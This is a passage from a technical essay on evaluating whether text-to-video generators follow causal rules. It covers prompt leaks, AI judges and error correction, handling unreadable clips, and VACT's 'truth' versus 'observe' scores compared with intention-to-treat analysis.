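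Counting these prompts, the share with faults is about 14% instead of 2%. (That is only for four scenarios, and most of the extra faults come from one of them.)

When a prompt leaks the outcome, a generator can get it right by following instructions, without having learned the causal rule. How much this raises the scores depends on how well the generator follows instructions. Yang and colleagues also made clips from prompts that deliberately included every outcome, and the judge still found only 55% to 63% of all the described values, so leaks can't have helped those generators much. A generator that followed instructions better would benefit more from leaks, which would make it look as if it had learned the rules.

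Some leaks are easy to miss. One of VACT's example prompts for the pool has a tiny stone "gently placed on the water". The words are meant to convey that the stone is small and slow, but they also suggest that it stays on top, when a stone should sink. Verbs like "plunge" and "settle" also hint at the outcome.

When a prompt leaves out a root, the generator fills it in. If the tester writes "a stone falls into the pool" and "a feather falls into the pool" without giving their speeds, the stone will probably hit the water faster, and density and speed will again be correlated, as they were in the archive.

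The third fault, changing a second variable, is the trouble with comparing a stone and a feather at all. A tester can avoid it by describing one kind of object and giving each root its own phrase:

| Root | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | a solid steel ball | a foam ball |
| Large | the size of a football | the size of a marble |
| Fast | hurled down at the water | released just above the water |

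A small, dense, slow object is described as "a solid steel ball the size of a marble, released just above the water". Changing "steel" to "foam" lowers the density without changing the shape, size or requested speed.

With a fixed template, the results may depend on its wording. The generator may handle the word "hurled" poorly, for example. Letting a language model write each prompt freely gives more variety, but the wording can then vary with the setting. In the butter prompts, the word "creamy" appears only when the butter is soft. It is better to write several templates and use each of them for all eight settings. Every phrase then occurs equally often with every combination of the other roots, and the tester can see whether one template gives different results from the rest.

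Good prompts can take a lot of checking. In the study by Cai and colleagues, two researchers independently drafted pairs of prompts, a third reviewed them, and all three had to approve each pair. They rejected about 37% of the drafts, mostly because the action didn't match the opening frame or the wording was too vague. They then used a language model to check whether the two prompts in each pair differed in exactly one respect. After all the corrections, the model still flagged 4.5% of the pairs, or about 14 of the 319. Cai and colleagues attribute these flags to random errors by the model.

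People check prompts more reliably when they don't know the intended values. Someone who sees "contact = true" above a prompt can easily overlook the word "missed" in it. A tester could show people only the prompts and have them write down the value of each root, or "not stated", and any outcome the prompt gives away. Any mismatch with the intended values is a fault to fix before paying for the video.

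## Reading variable values off generated content

The usual way to read a finished clip's variables is to turn each one into a question that a judge can answer with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Specific wording sets the same cut-off for every clip. For example, "Does water rise higher than the object is wide?" can replace "Is there a splash?", which leaves the judge to decide how much water counts.

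### How VACT questions a clip

VACT prompts GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to write one question for each variable without assuming anything about the other variables. Yang and colleagues checked 20 of these questions by hand and passed all of them, although two seem to break the instruction. "Does the ice block break when struck?" assumes that the hammer hits the ice, and another question assumes that somebody has used the broom. If the hammer misses, both "no" and "cannot tell" are reasonable answers.

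Another of the 20 questions is whether a dye is soluble in water. Viewers can only tell by watching the water change colour, which is one of the outcomes. A judge that sees coloured water will conclude that the dye is soluble, so the rule that soluble dye colours water can hardly fail. The same thing could happen at the pool if the judge decides a grey ball is dense because it sank. One remedy is to ask about Dense, Large and Fast using only the frames before the object touches the water.

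The judge is GPT-4o, which receives every tenth frame as a still image, or one image every 0.42 seconds at 24 frames a second. Yang and colleagues also tried Gemini, which took one frame per second, but GPT-4o did better. A splash that lasts 0.3 seconds would appear in one of GPT-4o's images about 72% of the time, but in one of Gemini's only 30% of the time.

VACT's prompt lists all the questions together, with outcomes before causes. Asking each question in a separate request would keep the answers independent, but it would cost more. For the pool, the order would be Ripples, Splash, Sink and then the three roots, so the judge would decide about the splash before it had answered "dense". The prompt also instructs the judge to rely strictly on the video. These precautions have limited effect because the judge sees the whole list from the start and can see the stone in the frames anyway. The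 reversed order also makes it easier to infer a cause from an outcome, as with the dye.

The judge may answer "N/A", meaning that it cannot tell, on six grounds:

1. The picture is too poor or unclear.
2. The clip is discontinuous or incomplete.
3. The judge can't observe or recognize the thing in question.
4. The clip doesn't provide enough context or evidence.
5. The answer is ambiguous.
6. The question is about an action, and an earlier action that it depends on is missing. For example, a ball can't bounce before it has hit the ground.

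The same prompt tells the judge to answer "false" when an object is absent or an event clearly didn't happen, which conflicts with some of these grounds. If a feather never reaches the water, the sixth ground requires "N/A" on the splash question, but this instruction requires "false". Under the pool rules, "false" is the correct answer for a feather, so a judge following this instruction would give the generator credit even though the feather never reached the water.

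Yang and colleagues checked the judge's answers for 36 clips made by four generators from nine prompts about a lit wooden block, a boot in mud and a knife in butter. They reported an accuracy of around 95%. In their tables, six of the 168 answers are marked wrong, an error rate of 3.6%. All the answers about butter were right, so the error rate for the other two scenes was 4.5%.

Three of the six mistakes concerned outcomes, and all three were false "yes" answers. The judge reported a reflection on the block twice and a mud splash once, but the people checking disagreed. Most people would expect a reflection and a splash in those scenes. Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but testers should worry most about this kind of error.

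Six of the 168 answers were "N/A", and Yang and colleagues accepted all six, including one in which GPT-4o explained that the camera angle hid the top of the boot. They report no other manual check of "N/A" answers, which make up 6% to 12% of answers for each generator in the benchmark.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

Suppose a generator gets an outcome right with probability *a*, and the judge misreads the outcome with probability *e*, whatever the clip shows. The clip earns a mark if the outcome and the reading are both right, or if they are both wrong:

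measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If the true accuracy is 0.90 and the judge errs 10% of the time, the measured accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A true accuracy of 0.70 becomes 0.66, and 0.50 stays at 0.50. These errors pull scores towards 0.50 and make good and bad generators look more alike.

A tester who knows *e* can reverse the calculation. If the measured accuracy is *m*, then

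*a* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

which gives (0.82 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.90 in the example. With an error rate of 5%, a VACT score of 57% would rise only to 58%, so independent misreadings of the outcomes can't explain why those scores are so low.

Judges usually make one kind of mistake more than the other. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the general equation for language models that act as judges. Let θ be the true share of clips with a splash and *p* the share in which the judge reports one. Let *q*₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real splashes that it reports, and *q*₀ its specificity, the share of clips without a splash that it reads correctly. Then

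*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge reports a splash in 30 of 100 clips of foam balls. It catches 95% of real splashes but also reports a splash in 20% of the clips that have none. The corrected share of clips with a splash is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10/0.75, or about 13%.

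If the same error rates apply to steel balls, the tester can correct the measured difference between the two materials by dividing it by 0.75, which turns 50 percentage points into 67.

To find the error rates, the tester needs a calibration set, a sample of clips that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected score with a confidence interval, and gives a method for dividing up the labelling to make the interval as short as possible. The error rates can be quite uncertain. If the judge reports a splash in 10 of 50 labelled clips without one, its false-alarm rate is 20%, give or take 11 points.

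The correction works badly for a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces the problem to the denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is close to zero when the judge does little better than guessing. A one-point change in the share the judge reports moves the corrected share by 1.3 points when the denominator is 0.75, and by almost seven points when it is 0.15.

That paper also warns that using the same error rates for several tested models assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them. This is doubtful for video, because a judge probably misreads blurry clips more often than sharp ones. An alternative, PPI++, uses human labels on clips from the model being tested. In its simplest form, it takes the share of labelled clips in which people saw the event, adds the share the judge reports for all clips, and subtracts the share the judge reports for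 the labelled ones. If people see splashes in 12% of the labelled foam-ball clips, and the judge reports 28% there and 30% overall, the estimate is 12 + 30 − 28 = 14%.

### Judges that fill in what usually happens

So far the judge's mistakes have been unrelated to the rule. But a judge with knowledge of the world may report no splash because the ball is foam, even though the clip shows a splash. Such errors favour the generator because they hide its violations of the rule.

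Take a generator that draws a splash every time. On a balanced sample its true score is 50%. Suppose that the judge reads every clip that follows the rules correctly, but in 30% of the clips that break them it reports what should have happened. Calling that share *f*, the measured score is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*f* = 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 65%

The usual correction moves the measured score further from the true score of 50%. The judge is wrong on 15% of all clips, and a tester who treats those errors as independent would calculate (0.65 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.30) = 71%.

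A tester can avoid this by measuring the judge's errors separately for clips that follow the rules and clips that break them. Here the error rates would be 0% and 30%, and (0.65 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) recovers the 50%. The calibration set needs many clips that break the rules, such as foam balls that throw up a big spray, because this judge would look nearly perfect on a set made mostly of ordinary clips.

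The tester can also test the judge directly by changing the frames it is given. One way is to cover the object in every frame, leave the water visible and ask about the splash again. If many answers change, the judge was probably relying on the object. Asking the same questions about blank frames shows which answers the judge gives without any evidence.

Some benchmarks give the judge a lot of information about what to expect. In *What-If World*, the judge sees both prompts and both videos, and its instructions describe the difference that should appear. In *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026), the judge also sees the prompt when it answers questions about physics, such as gravity and objects passing through each other. A prompt can help the judge find the right object, but it also reveals what the clip is supposed to show.

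Cai and colleagues try to reduce the judge's errors with detailed warnings. One warning covers videos in which a car should be catching up with the car in front. The gap may close because the front car has slowed down, so the judge must check how quickly road markings and roadside objects pass the camera. The judge must also fail a video for any single violation, which works against a bias towards passing. Without separate error rates for passes and failures, it is hard to know whether the rule and the bias cancel out.

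*PhyMetric* (2026) examines a related risk. It gives the judge a written description of the relevant physics, and if the same model writes the description and judges the video, it may just agree with itself. The study therefore combines three judges with descriptions from four other language models, and with no description. This can show whether a judge favours its own text, but it can't rule out that a judge copies the expected answer from another model's description. A comparison with people who haven't read any description is therefore still necessary, and *PhyMetric* includes one in which 50 people answered from the video alone.

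### How often judges agree with people

Cai and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human labels on 421 samples. The judge agreed with people on 82.3% of decisions, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (84.0%). That level of agreement still leaves room for many errors.

If two people make independent mistakes at the same rate and agree 84% of the time, each is wrong about 9% of the time. A judge that agrees with such people 82.3% of the time is wrong about 11% of the time. These figures would be too low if people and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they all expect a hard-braking car to stop quickly.

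Average agreement with people can also make a weak judge look accurate when most answers are the same. The judge in *What-If World* marked about three-quarters of outcomes as failures. If people did too, a program that always answered "fail" would agree with them on about 75% of outcomes without watching anything. Reporting sensitivity and specificity for each type of question would show how well the judge recognizes failures and successes separately.

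*PhysicsLENS* (2026) uses a measure on which this trick doesn't help. The measure is the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen good video than to a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. The paper tested ten open-weight models as judges on 439 human-labelled videos. Many scored close to 0.5 when asked only whether a video was physically plausible. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, scored 0.55 on videos where the relevant physics was observable. Eight of the ten did better when asked more specific questions about physical errors.

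This supports VACT's approach of asking about one variable at a time. But judging plausibility is harder than detecting a splash, because it requires knowing what should have happened as well as what did. The low scores therefore don't mean these models would be equally bad at reading the pool variables.

The human labels also need clear rules. In *Physics Question Scene Graph*, a 2026 benchmark, people judge the physics separately from whether the video matches the prompt. They judge the physics by real-world standards and make no allowance for the limits of generators. If the prompt asked for a stone and the clip shows a feather, someone following these rules would mark the object as wrong but judge the splash by what a feather would do.

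### What to do when the judge cannot tell

Yang and colleagues leave "N/A" answers out of all their scores. They acknowledge that this can inflate a score if a generator produces unreadable clips mainly where it does badly. Excluding these answers can also make an effect appear where there is none.

Suppose a generator ignores speed and draws a splash in half of its clips of small steel balls, whatever the prompt. The tester makes 100 fast and 100 slow clips. In the fast ones, motion blur sometimes hides the moment when the ball lands. A splash is still visible through the blur, but if there is none, the judge often can't tell:

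| Requested speed | Splash | No splash | Cannot tell | Splash rate without "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 20 | 30 | 71% |
| Slow | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

After dropping the unreadable clips, the tester finds that speed raises the chance of a splash by 21 percentage points, although the true effect is zero. This is Berkson's paradox again, because both the requested speed and the splash affect whether a clip is readable. Replacing each unreadable clip with a new one until the judge can answer produces the same bias.

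The safest alternative is to report bounds. If none of the 30 unreadable clips contains a splash, the rate for fast throws is 50%, and if all of them do, it is 80%. The effect of speed is therefore between 0 and 30 percentage points, a range that includes the true effect. The rules predict a splash for the fast balls and none for the slow ones, so the generator's score is between 50% and 65%. Dropping the unreadable clips and averaging the two groups gives 61%.

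Another option is to count "cannot tell" as a failure. This gives the correct 50% here, but only because every unreadable clip happened to be a mistake. It makes sense for someone who needs usable footage, but as a test of whether the generator follows the physics, it counts blurry clips as physics errors. *What-If World* counts actions that never happen as failures, and about half of its failed outcomes involve such an action.

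The choice makes a difference in VACT's own results. These are the figures for how often clips matched prompts that described every variable:

| Generator | Correct | Wrong | N/A | Score without N/A | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 48% | 39% | 14% | 55% | 48–62% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 52% | 40% | 8% | 56% | 52–60% |
| Pika | 52% | 38% | 11% | 57% | 52–63% |

CogVideoX-2B and Pika gave the same share of correct values, so Pika's small lead comes entirely from leaving out more "N/A" answers. When Yang and colleagues compared the two models on a single SCM, they could distinguish them after dropping "N/A" answers, but not at any sample size when they counted those answers as wrong.

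Bounds become too wide to be useful when a large share of answers is missing. Having a person look at the unreadable clips then helps, since some may be unclear only to the AI judge.

### Measuring the picture directly

For some variables, a program can measure the picture instead of asking a judge. Object tracking finds the outline of an object in each frame and records where it goes. Suppose a ball that should be 22 cm across is 44 pixels wide, so each pixel covers half a centimetre. If the ball moves 50 pixels between frames in a clip with 24 frames a second, its speed is 25 cm × 24, or 6 metres per second. That is the cut-off for Fast used earlier. This measurement doesn't depend on what usually happens to balls.

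The speed of a ball measured from generated video depends on the scale and on the time between frames. If the generator draws the scene in slow motion, the ball will seem too slow. If the ball flies towards the camera, it may hardly move across the picture. Generated objects also change shape or vanish, which can make a tracker lose them or jump to something else.

A motion map (optical flow) estimates how each small part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. It suits water, which has no fixed outline to track. A program could record a splash when enough of the picture just above the surface moves upwards after the object lands. But it could also record a splash when the camera shakes or a bird passes, and it could miss spray that appears suddenly without moving.

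| Variable | What an AI judge can miss | What direct measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Material that looks like another, such as painted foam | Nearly everything, because movement reveals density mainly through its effects |
| Large | Size, if nothing nearby gives the scale | The same |
| Fast | Movement between the frames it receives | Slow motion, or movement towards the camera |
| Sink | An object that disappears instead of sinking | The same, if the tracker loses the object |
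| Splash | A brief splash, or one it doesn't expect | Spray that it confuses with waves or camera movement |
| Ripples | Faint ripples in a still image | Ripples that it confuses with moving reflections |

If the tester has a correct video of the same scene, the program can compare the generated video with it. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control* uses the average difference between pixels and the overlap between regions, but leaves both measures out when there is no paired reference video. Most text prompts have no reference video, and a single one would be too strict because a stone can land in many places and still make a correct splash.

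Measurements need validation too. *PVBench* (2026) applies physical measurements to individual objects in about 7,200 generated videos. In the study that validated its automatic evaluators, ten trained people scored each sample. *PhyMetric* treats the accuracy of the human majority as a ceiling for any automatic judge when a video is ambiguous, but people aren't always the better standard, because a tracker may detect a small change in speed that nobody can see.

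In *PhysicsLENS*, combining the models' judgments with signals measured from the video improved agreement with people. In the pool example, a tester could use tracking for speed and sinking, an AI judge for the material, and both for the splash. Where tracking and the judge disagree, a person can watch the clip without knowing the prompt or either answer.

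## Scoring whether the rules were followed

Once the judge has answered its questions, the tester has a requested and an observed value for every root, and an observed value for every outcome. VACT computes three measures from these values. Text consistency is the share of requested values that appear in the clips. Generation consistency measures how much the outcomes vary between clips with the same root values. Rule consistency is how often the outcomes match the rules.

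Six invented clips are enough to calculate all three. A tester asks three times for a small steel ball thrown fast at the water and three times for a small foam one. Every ball in the clips is small, as requested, so the rule for Splash reduces to Dense AND Fast.

| Clip | Requested | Ball in the clip | Splash in the clip | Rule applied to the request | Rule applied to the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
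| 1 | steel, fast | steel, fast | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | steel, fast | steel, slow | no | yes | no |
| 3 | steel, fast | steel, fast | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | foam, fast | foam, fast | no | no | no |
| 5 | foam, fast | foam, fast | yes | no | no |
| 6 | foam, fast | steel, fast | yes | no | yes |

For text consistency, the formula is

text consistency = root values that match the request ÷ (clips × roots)

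Clip 2 has the wrong speed and clip 6 the wrong material, so the score is 16/18, or 89%. (VACT also has a version for prompts that state the outcomes, which counts the outcomes too.)

For generation consistency, the tester groups the clips by their root values. If a share *p* of a group shows a splash, the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)

which is 0 when all the clips agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The score is the average over groups and outcomes, so lower means more stable. Two of the three steel requests produced a splash, and so did two of the three foam requests. Both groups have a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22.

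The tester can also group the clips by the roots visible in them. Clips 1, 3 and 6 all show a fast steel ball and a splash, so their variance is 0. Clips 4 and 5 show a fast foam ball, but only one has a splash, so their variance is 0.25. Clip 2 is alone in its group, so its variance is 0, although a single clip can't show whether anything is stable. The average of the three variances is 0.08.

Rule consistency has the same two versions, called "truth" and "observe":

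- "truth" = share of clips whose outcome matches the rule applied to the requested roots
- "observe" = share of clips whose outcome matches the rule applied to the parents seen in the clip

Clips 1, 3 and 4 pass on "truth", for a score of 50%. Every clip except the fifth passes on "observe", for a score of 83%. Clip 2 shows why the scores differ. The tester wanted a fast throw and got a slow one. Under the pool rules, a small steel ball that enters slowly shouldn't splash.

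Balanced sampling ensures that half of the requests call for a splash, but the tester doesn't control which conditions appear in the clips. The "observe" version therefore gives half of the weight to the clips whose visible conditions predict a splash and half to the rest. If only two of 20 clips meet that description, those two count for half the score, and a mistake in one of them lowers the score by 25 points.

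When an outcome's parents are themselves outcomes, "observe" uses their observed values too, so it compares the ripples with the splash in the clip.

### What ten generators scored in early 2025

Yang and colleagues presented VACT at a workshop on shortcut learning at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They had tested six open generators and four commercial ones:

| Generator | Requested roots found | Rules, "truth" | Rules, "observe" | Rules with at least 95% on "observe" |
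|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 1.0 | 64% | 57% | 71% | 20% |
| Hailuo | 64% | 59% | 73% | 17% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 64% | 56% | 71% | 14% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 63% | 59% | 72% | 23% |
| HunyuanVideo | 63% | 57% | 70% | 18% |
| Gen-3 Alpha | 63% | 57% | 74% | 23% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 61% | 55% | 72% | 15% |
| Pyramid Flow | 61% | 56% | 72% | 21% |
| Pika | 60% | 56% | 76% | 26% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 58% | 53% | 73% | 23% |

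Guessing would score 50% in each of the first three columns. The generators' scores are too close to rank them, because most of the differences are about as large as the margins of error.

A "truth" score is easier to interpret as an effect. On a balanced sample,

score = ½ × P(splash when the rule predicts one) + ½ × (1 − P(splash when it doesn't))

so the difference between the two probabilities is twice the score minus 1. The ten generators average 56.5%. Asking for conditions that should produce an outcome therefore made that outcome only about 13 percentage points more common, when it should have made it 100 points more common. The average "observe" score, 72%, corresponds to a difference of about 45 points.

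The results in the last column are not as bad as they look, because with 20 equally weighted clips, a score of 95% allows only one error. If a generator followed a rule perfectly but the judge misread 5% of the outcomes, the rule would reach 95% only about three times in four. On "truth", between 0% and 4% of rules reached 95%.

These figures describe an older generation of models. *What-If World*, the benchmark of paired driving and robot-arm videos, differs from VACT but includes one of the same generators and successors to two others. Cai and colleagues found that CogVideoX1.5-5B carried out the prompted action in 33% of single videos, compared with 54% for Kling 3.0 and 69% for Grok Imagine. The 33% isn't comparable with the same generator's 61% in VACT, because a yes-or-no root, unlike a specific action, is right half the time by chance.

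The newer results also show that a generator can follow the prompt and still get the outcome wrong. HunyuanVideo 1.5 showed the requested difference between the two actions in 20.4% of pairs and the right difference in outcome in 10.7%. Even if all the right outcomes occurred in pairs with the right actions, the generator got the outcome wrong in nearly half of those pairs. For Grok Imagine the figures are 49% and 45%, so failures to draw the requested actions could account for most of its wrong outcomes.

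### What the "observe" score measures

The "observe" score is associational in Pearl's hierarchy, because the generator produces both the ball and the splash and the tester sets neither directly. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe "observe" as isolating the direct relationship between cause and effect, because it removes the errors that come from drawing the wrong conditions.

Suppose a generator ignores its prompts and picks at random between two clips, one of a stone making a splash and one of a feather landing without a splash. Both clips follow the pool rules, so the generator scores 100% on "observe". It scores 50% on "truth", because each clip is equally likely whatever the tester requests. Shuffled real footage would also score 100% on "observe" if the rules were correct and the judge made no mistakes.

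The score doesn't show the direction of causation either. A generator could determine the splash first and then add a stone to match, and it would get the same score as one that determined the stone first.

"Observe" measures whether a clip is consistent with itself. That is useful to somebody who wants realistic footage and doesn't mind which scene appears, but it is risky as a training signal. Yang and colleagues suggest using scores for individual clips to select material for further training, or as rewards in reinforcement learning. If "observe" were the only reward, a generator could learn to respond to every prompt with the scene it produces most reliably.

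The obvious reply is that nobody has to use "observe" alone, because the two scores together separate prompt-following from rule-following:

| | High "observe" | Low "observe" |
|---|---|---|
| **High "truth"** | Draws the requested conditions and the right outcome | Draws the outcome that fits the request, but the wrong conditions |
| **Low "truth"** | Draws believable scenes that don't match the request | Draws scenes that break the rules |

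This works well for extreme cases like the generator with two clips. For scores in the middle, some arithmetic helps. Let *m* be the share of clips in which the visible conditions predict the same outcome as the requested ones, and *o* the "observe" score. If the two kinds of error are independent,

"truth" = *m* × *o* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *o*)

Substituting the ten generators' averages, 0.565 and 0.724, gives *m* = 0.65. This is close to the 62% of root values that appeared as requested, although the two figures measure the same thing only when an outcome has a single cause. The averages therefore fit a generator that draws suitable conditions about two-thirds of the time and draws an outcome that matches them almost three-quarters of the time.

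But an outcome can match the visible conditions without depending on them, and this can give a generator a high "observe" score even if it responds to some of its prompts. Medical researchers have studied a very similar problem.

### Patients who don't take their pills

In the Coronary Drug Project, an example in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, researchers tested whether several drugs, including clofibrate, prevented heart disease. After five years, 20.0% of the clofibrate group and 20.9% of the placebo group had died, so clofibrate did not appear to reduce deaths. But about a third of the patients in each group had taken less than 80% of their pills, and the researchers wondered whether this had obscured a benefit.

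Comparing the people who took the drug with the people who didn't can mislead, because people who take their pills differ in other ways from those who don't. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes an analysis of women who were all on a placebo. Those who took less than 80% of their pills broke their hips at twice the rate of the others and died at about 1.6 times the rate. Another study found fewer car and workplace accidents among people who took their placebo reliably. The pills contained no drug, so the most likely explanation is that careful or healthy people are more likely to take them.

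*A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* describes three ways to analyse such a trial. Intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the treatment the researchers assigned. Per-protocol analysis makes the same comparison but keeps only the people who followed their assignment. As-treated analysis compares people by the treatment they actually received. Per-protocol and as-treated analyses are prone to selection bias.

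A "truth" score is an intention-to-treat analysis, with the prompt as the assignment, and an "observe" score is an as-treated analysis. To see how far apart they can be, suppose a tester has 100 seeds and uses each one twice, once to ask for a large steel ball thrown fast and once for a large foam one. All the balls appear large and fast, so only density should matter. The seeds behave as follows:

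| Seeds | When the tester asks for steel | When the tester asks for foam |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | steel ball, splash | steel ball, splash |
| 30 | foam ball, no splash | foam ball, no splash |
| 40 | steel ball, splash | foam ball, splash |

For 60 of the seeds, the prompt has no effect. The other 40 produce the requested ball but splash either way. Changing the material never changes the splash, yet two of the three analyses find a large effect:

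| Analysis | Splash rate with steel | Splash rate with foam | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat (by request) | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 points |
| Per-protocol (requested ball appears) | 70 of 70 | 40 of 70 | 43 points |
| As-treated (by visible ball) | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 points |

This generator scores 50% on "truth" and 80% on "observe", which is higher than any of the ten generators that Yang and colleagues tested. The seed is a confounder here, like a patient's general health, because some seeds lead to both a steel ball and a splash, and others to neither.

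Dropping the clips that don't show the requested condition doesn't solve the problem, as the per-protocol row shows. It also removes the clips that are hard to generate. In *What-If World*, when both videos in a pair individually passed every check, the pair nearly always had the right outcome, but such pairs were a small minority and probably the easier ones.

The request itself is a better tool for finding out what the visible ball does. The tester assigned it at random, so it can serve as an instrumental variable, as route length did in the CARLA study:

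effect of the ball = effect of the request on the splash ÷ effect of the request on the ball

Asking for steel instead of foam raises the number of steel balls from 30 to 70 and leaves the number of splashes unchanged, so the effect is 0/40 = 0. For the generator with two clips, the formula gives 0/0. The effect should be undefined here, because a generator whose output doesn't depend on the request provides no evidence about what would happen if the ball changed.

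Statisticians call this ratio the complier average causal effect. It applies only to the compliers, here the 40 seeds that produce the requested ball. The other 60 never show both materials, so their effect is unknown. If switching material would change the splash for all 60 in the direction the rule predicts, the average effect over all 100 seeds would be 60 points. If it would not change the splash for any of them, the average would be zero. *Mendelian randomization with a binary exposure variable* notes that, in general, a trial with non-compliance gives only bounds on the average effect for everyone unless researchers add assumptions.

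The ratio also needs two assumptions. One is that no seed produces the opposite of what the tester requests. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments, calls such a case a defier. A badly worded prompt could cause this, as when "a ball that isn't made of steel" might lead a generator to draw steel. A tester who controls the seed can check for defiers by running it with both prompts, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments at the same moment.

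The other assumption is that the request affects the splash only through the ball. In a drug trial, researchers hide from patients which pill they are getting, so that the assignment can affect their health only through the pill. With a generator, the word "steel" in the prompt might lead to a splash even when the ball in the video looks like foam. A tester can avoid this by showing the ball in the opening frame and using the same prompt for both materials.

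"Truth" is the better of the two scores to use as the headline figure. According to *Why intention-to-treat matters*, intention-to-treat is usually the primary analysis in a trial because it preserves the benefits of randomization and measures the effect of prescribing a treatment. For a generator, the equivalent is the effect a user gets by changing the prompt.

### Do generators draw the same outcome every time?

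Yang and colleagues suspect that the generators often produce a fixed outcome regardless of the conditions. Their main evidence is generation consistency, which was between 0.07 and 0.10 when they grouped clips by requested roots and between 0.06 and 0.09 when they grouped them by visible roots. They consider these values low, which suggests that the outcomes are stable. Nearly 40% of the root values in the clips were wrong, yet regrouping the clips by what they showed made little difference, as one would expect if the outcomes didn't depend on the roots.

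The outcomes are less stable than Yang and colleagues suggest. They translate a variance of 0.1 into outcomes that deviate from the usual result about 12% of the time. But each group has only three clips, and variance calculated from so few clips is too low on average. Even if every outcome were a coin toss, the calculated variance would average 0.17, not 0.25. Correcting for this raises the deviation rate from 12% to 18%.

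The scores are easier to read as a rate of disagreement. Three clips either all agree, which gives a variance of 0, or split two to one, which gives a variance of 0.22. An average variance between 0.07 and 0.10 therefore means that roughly 32% to 45% of the groups were split. With coin tosses, 75% would be.

The two ways of grouping are also harder to compare than they seem, because grouping by visible roots produces groups of different sizes, and any clip alone in its group counts as perfectly stable.

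The "observe" scores give a better test of the hypothesis. An outcome that never changes scores 50% under the "observe" weights, just as it does with balanced requests. The ten generators scored between 70% and 76%, so their outcomes can't all be constant.

The exception is when the visible conditions are constant too, for example because every clip shows a large steel ball thrown fast. The conditions then predict a splash in every clip, so the formula for the weights divides by zero, and the score depends on how the program handles that.

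Some outcomes could still be constant, but at most about four in ten, apart from the exception above. A constant outcome scores 50%, so it must be among the rules that fall below 65% on "observe". Yang and colleagues put these at nearly 30% of the rules, but in their own results the share ranges from 34% for Pika and Hailuo to 44% for HunyuanVideo.

A mixture fits the averages better than either extreme. Suppose that 40% of outcomes are constant. To match the average scores, the other 60% need to score about 61% on "truth" and 87% on "observe". If these outcomes vary independently from clip to clip, it is possible to work out how often three clips with the same request would disagree:

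| | "Truth" | "Observe" | Groups of three that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome constant | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Every outcome varies | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| 40% constant, 60% vary | 57% | 72% | 43% |
| Average of the ten generators | 57% | 72% | 38% |

Only the last column tests the mixture, because the other two match by construction. Other mixtures would fit about as well, including one in which more outcomes are nearly constant. Still, the table suggests that Yang and colleagues are right about a substantial minority of outcomes and that the rest usually match the conditions in the clip. We can't tell from "observe" whether those outcomes depend on the conditions.

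Their case studies support this. In three SCMs about a burning candle in wind and rain, the candle should have gone out 11, 10 and 10 times. In Gen-3 Alpha's clips it went out 2, 0 and 3 times, so it wrongly stayed lit in at least 26 of 31 cases. They report the same pattern for pencil marks that an eraser should remove. In another scenario, dye never spreads evenly through the water, whether or not somebody stirs it, although a clip of a few seconds may be too short to show it spreading fully.

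The candle counts show that the outcome hardly changed, but they don't show why. The expected numbers probably come from the prompts, since the balanced samples specify about ten extinguished candles in each SCM. If the generator never drew the wind and rain, a burning candle was correct for the scene it drew. To tell whether the generator broke the rule or left out the weather, a tester would need to count burning candles only in clips with visible wind or rain.

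A generator may also rarely draw a candle that has gone out, whatever the prompt. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests image generators for this with two kinds of prompt for scenes that contradict ordinary experience. One describes the unusual picture directly, and the other gives a changed rule from which the generator has to work out the picture. All the models scored lower on the unusual scenes than on ordinary ones. Rephrasing the names of objects and attributes improved the scores, which is consistent with the models relying on what such objects normally look like.

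For the candle, the two prompts could be "a candle that the wind has just blown out" and "a candle in a strong wind". If the candle is still lit in both images, the generator may have trouble drawing a blown-out candle, so the test shows little about whether it has learned what wind does.

Finally, an outcome can be stable because the generator follows the wrong rule. Suppose that a generator draws every requested condition correctly but makes a splash for every large object and for nothing else. Repeating a request always gives the same result, so its generation consistency is 0, the best possible score. It is right in two of the three settings that should have a splash and three of the five that shouldn't, for a balanced score of 63%. A table of splash rates for the eight requested settings would distinguish this generator from one with a constant outcome, which has the same rate in every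 row. This generator has a rate of 100% in the four rows with large objects and 0% in the others.

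## Causal models and free text

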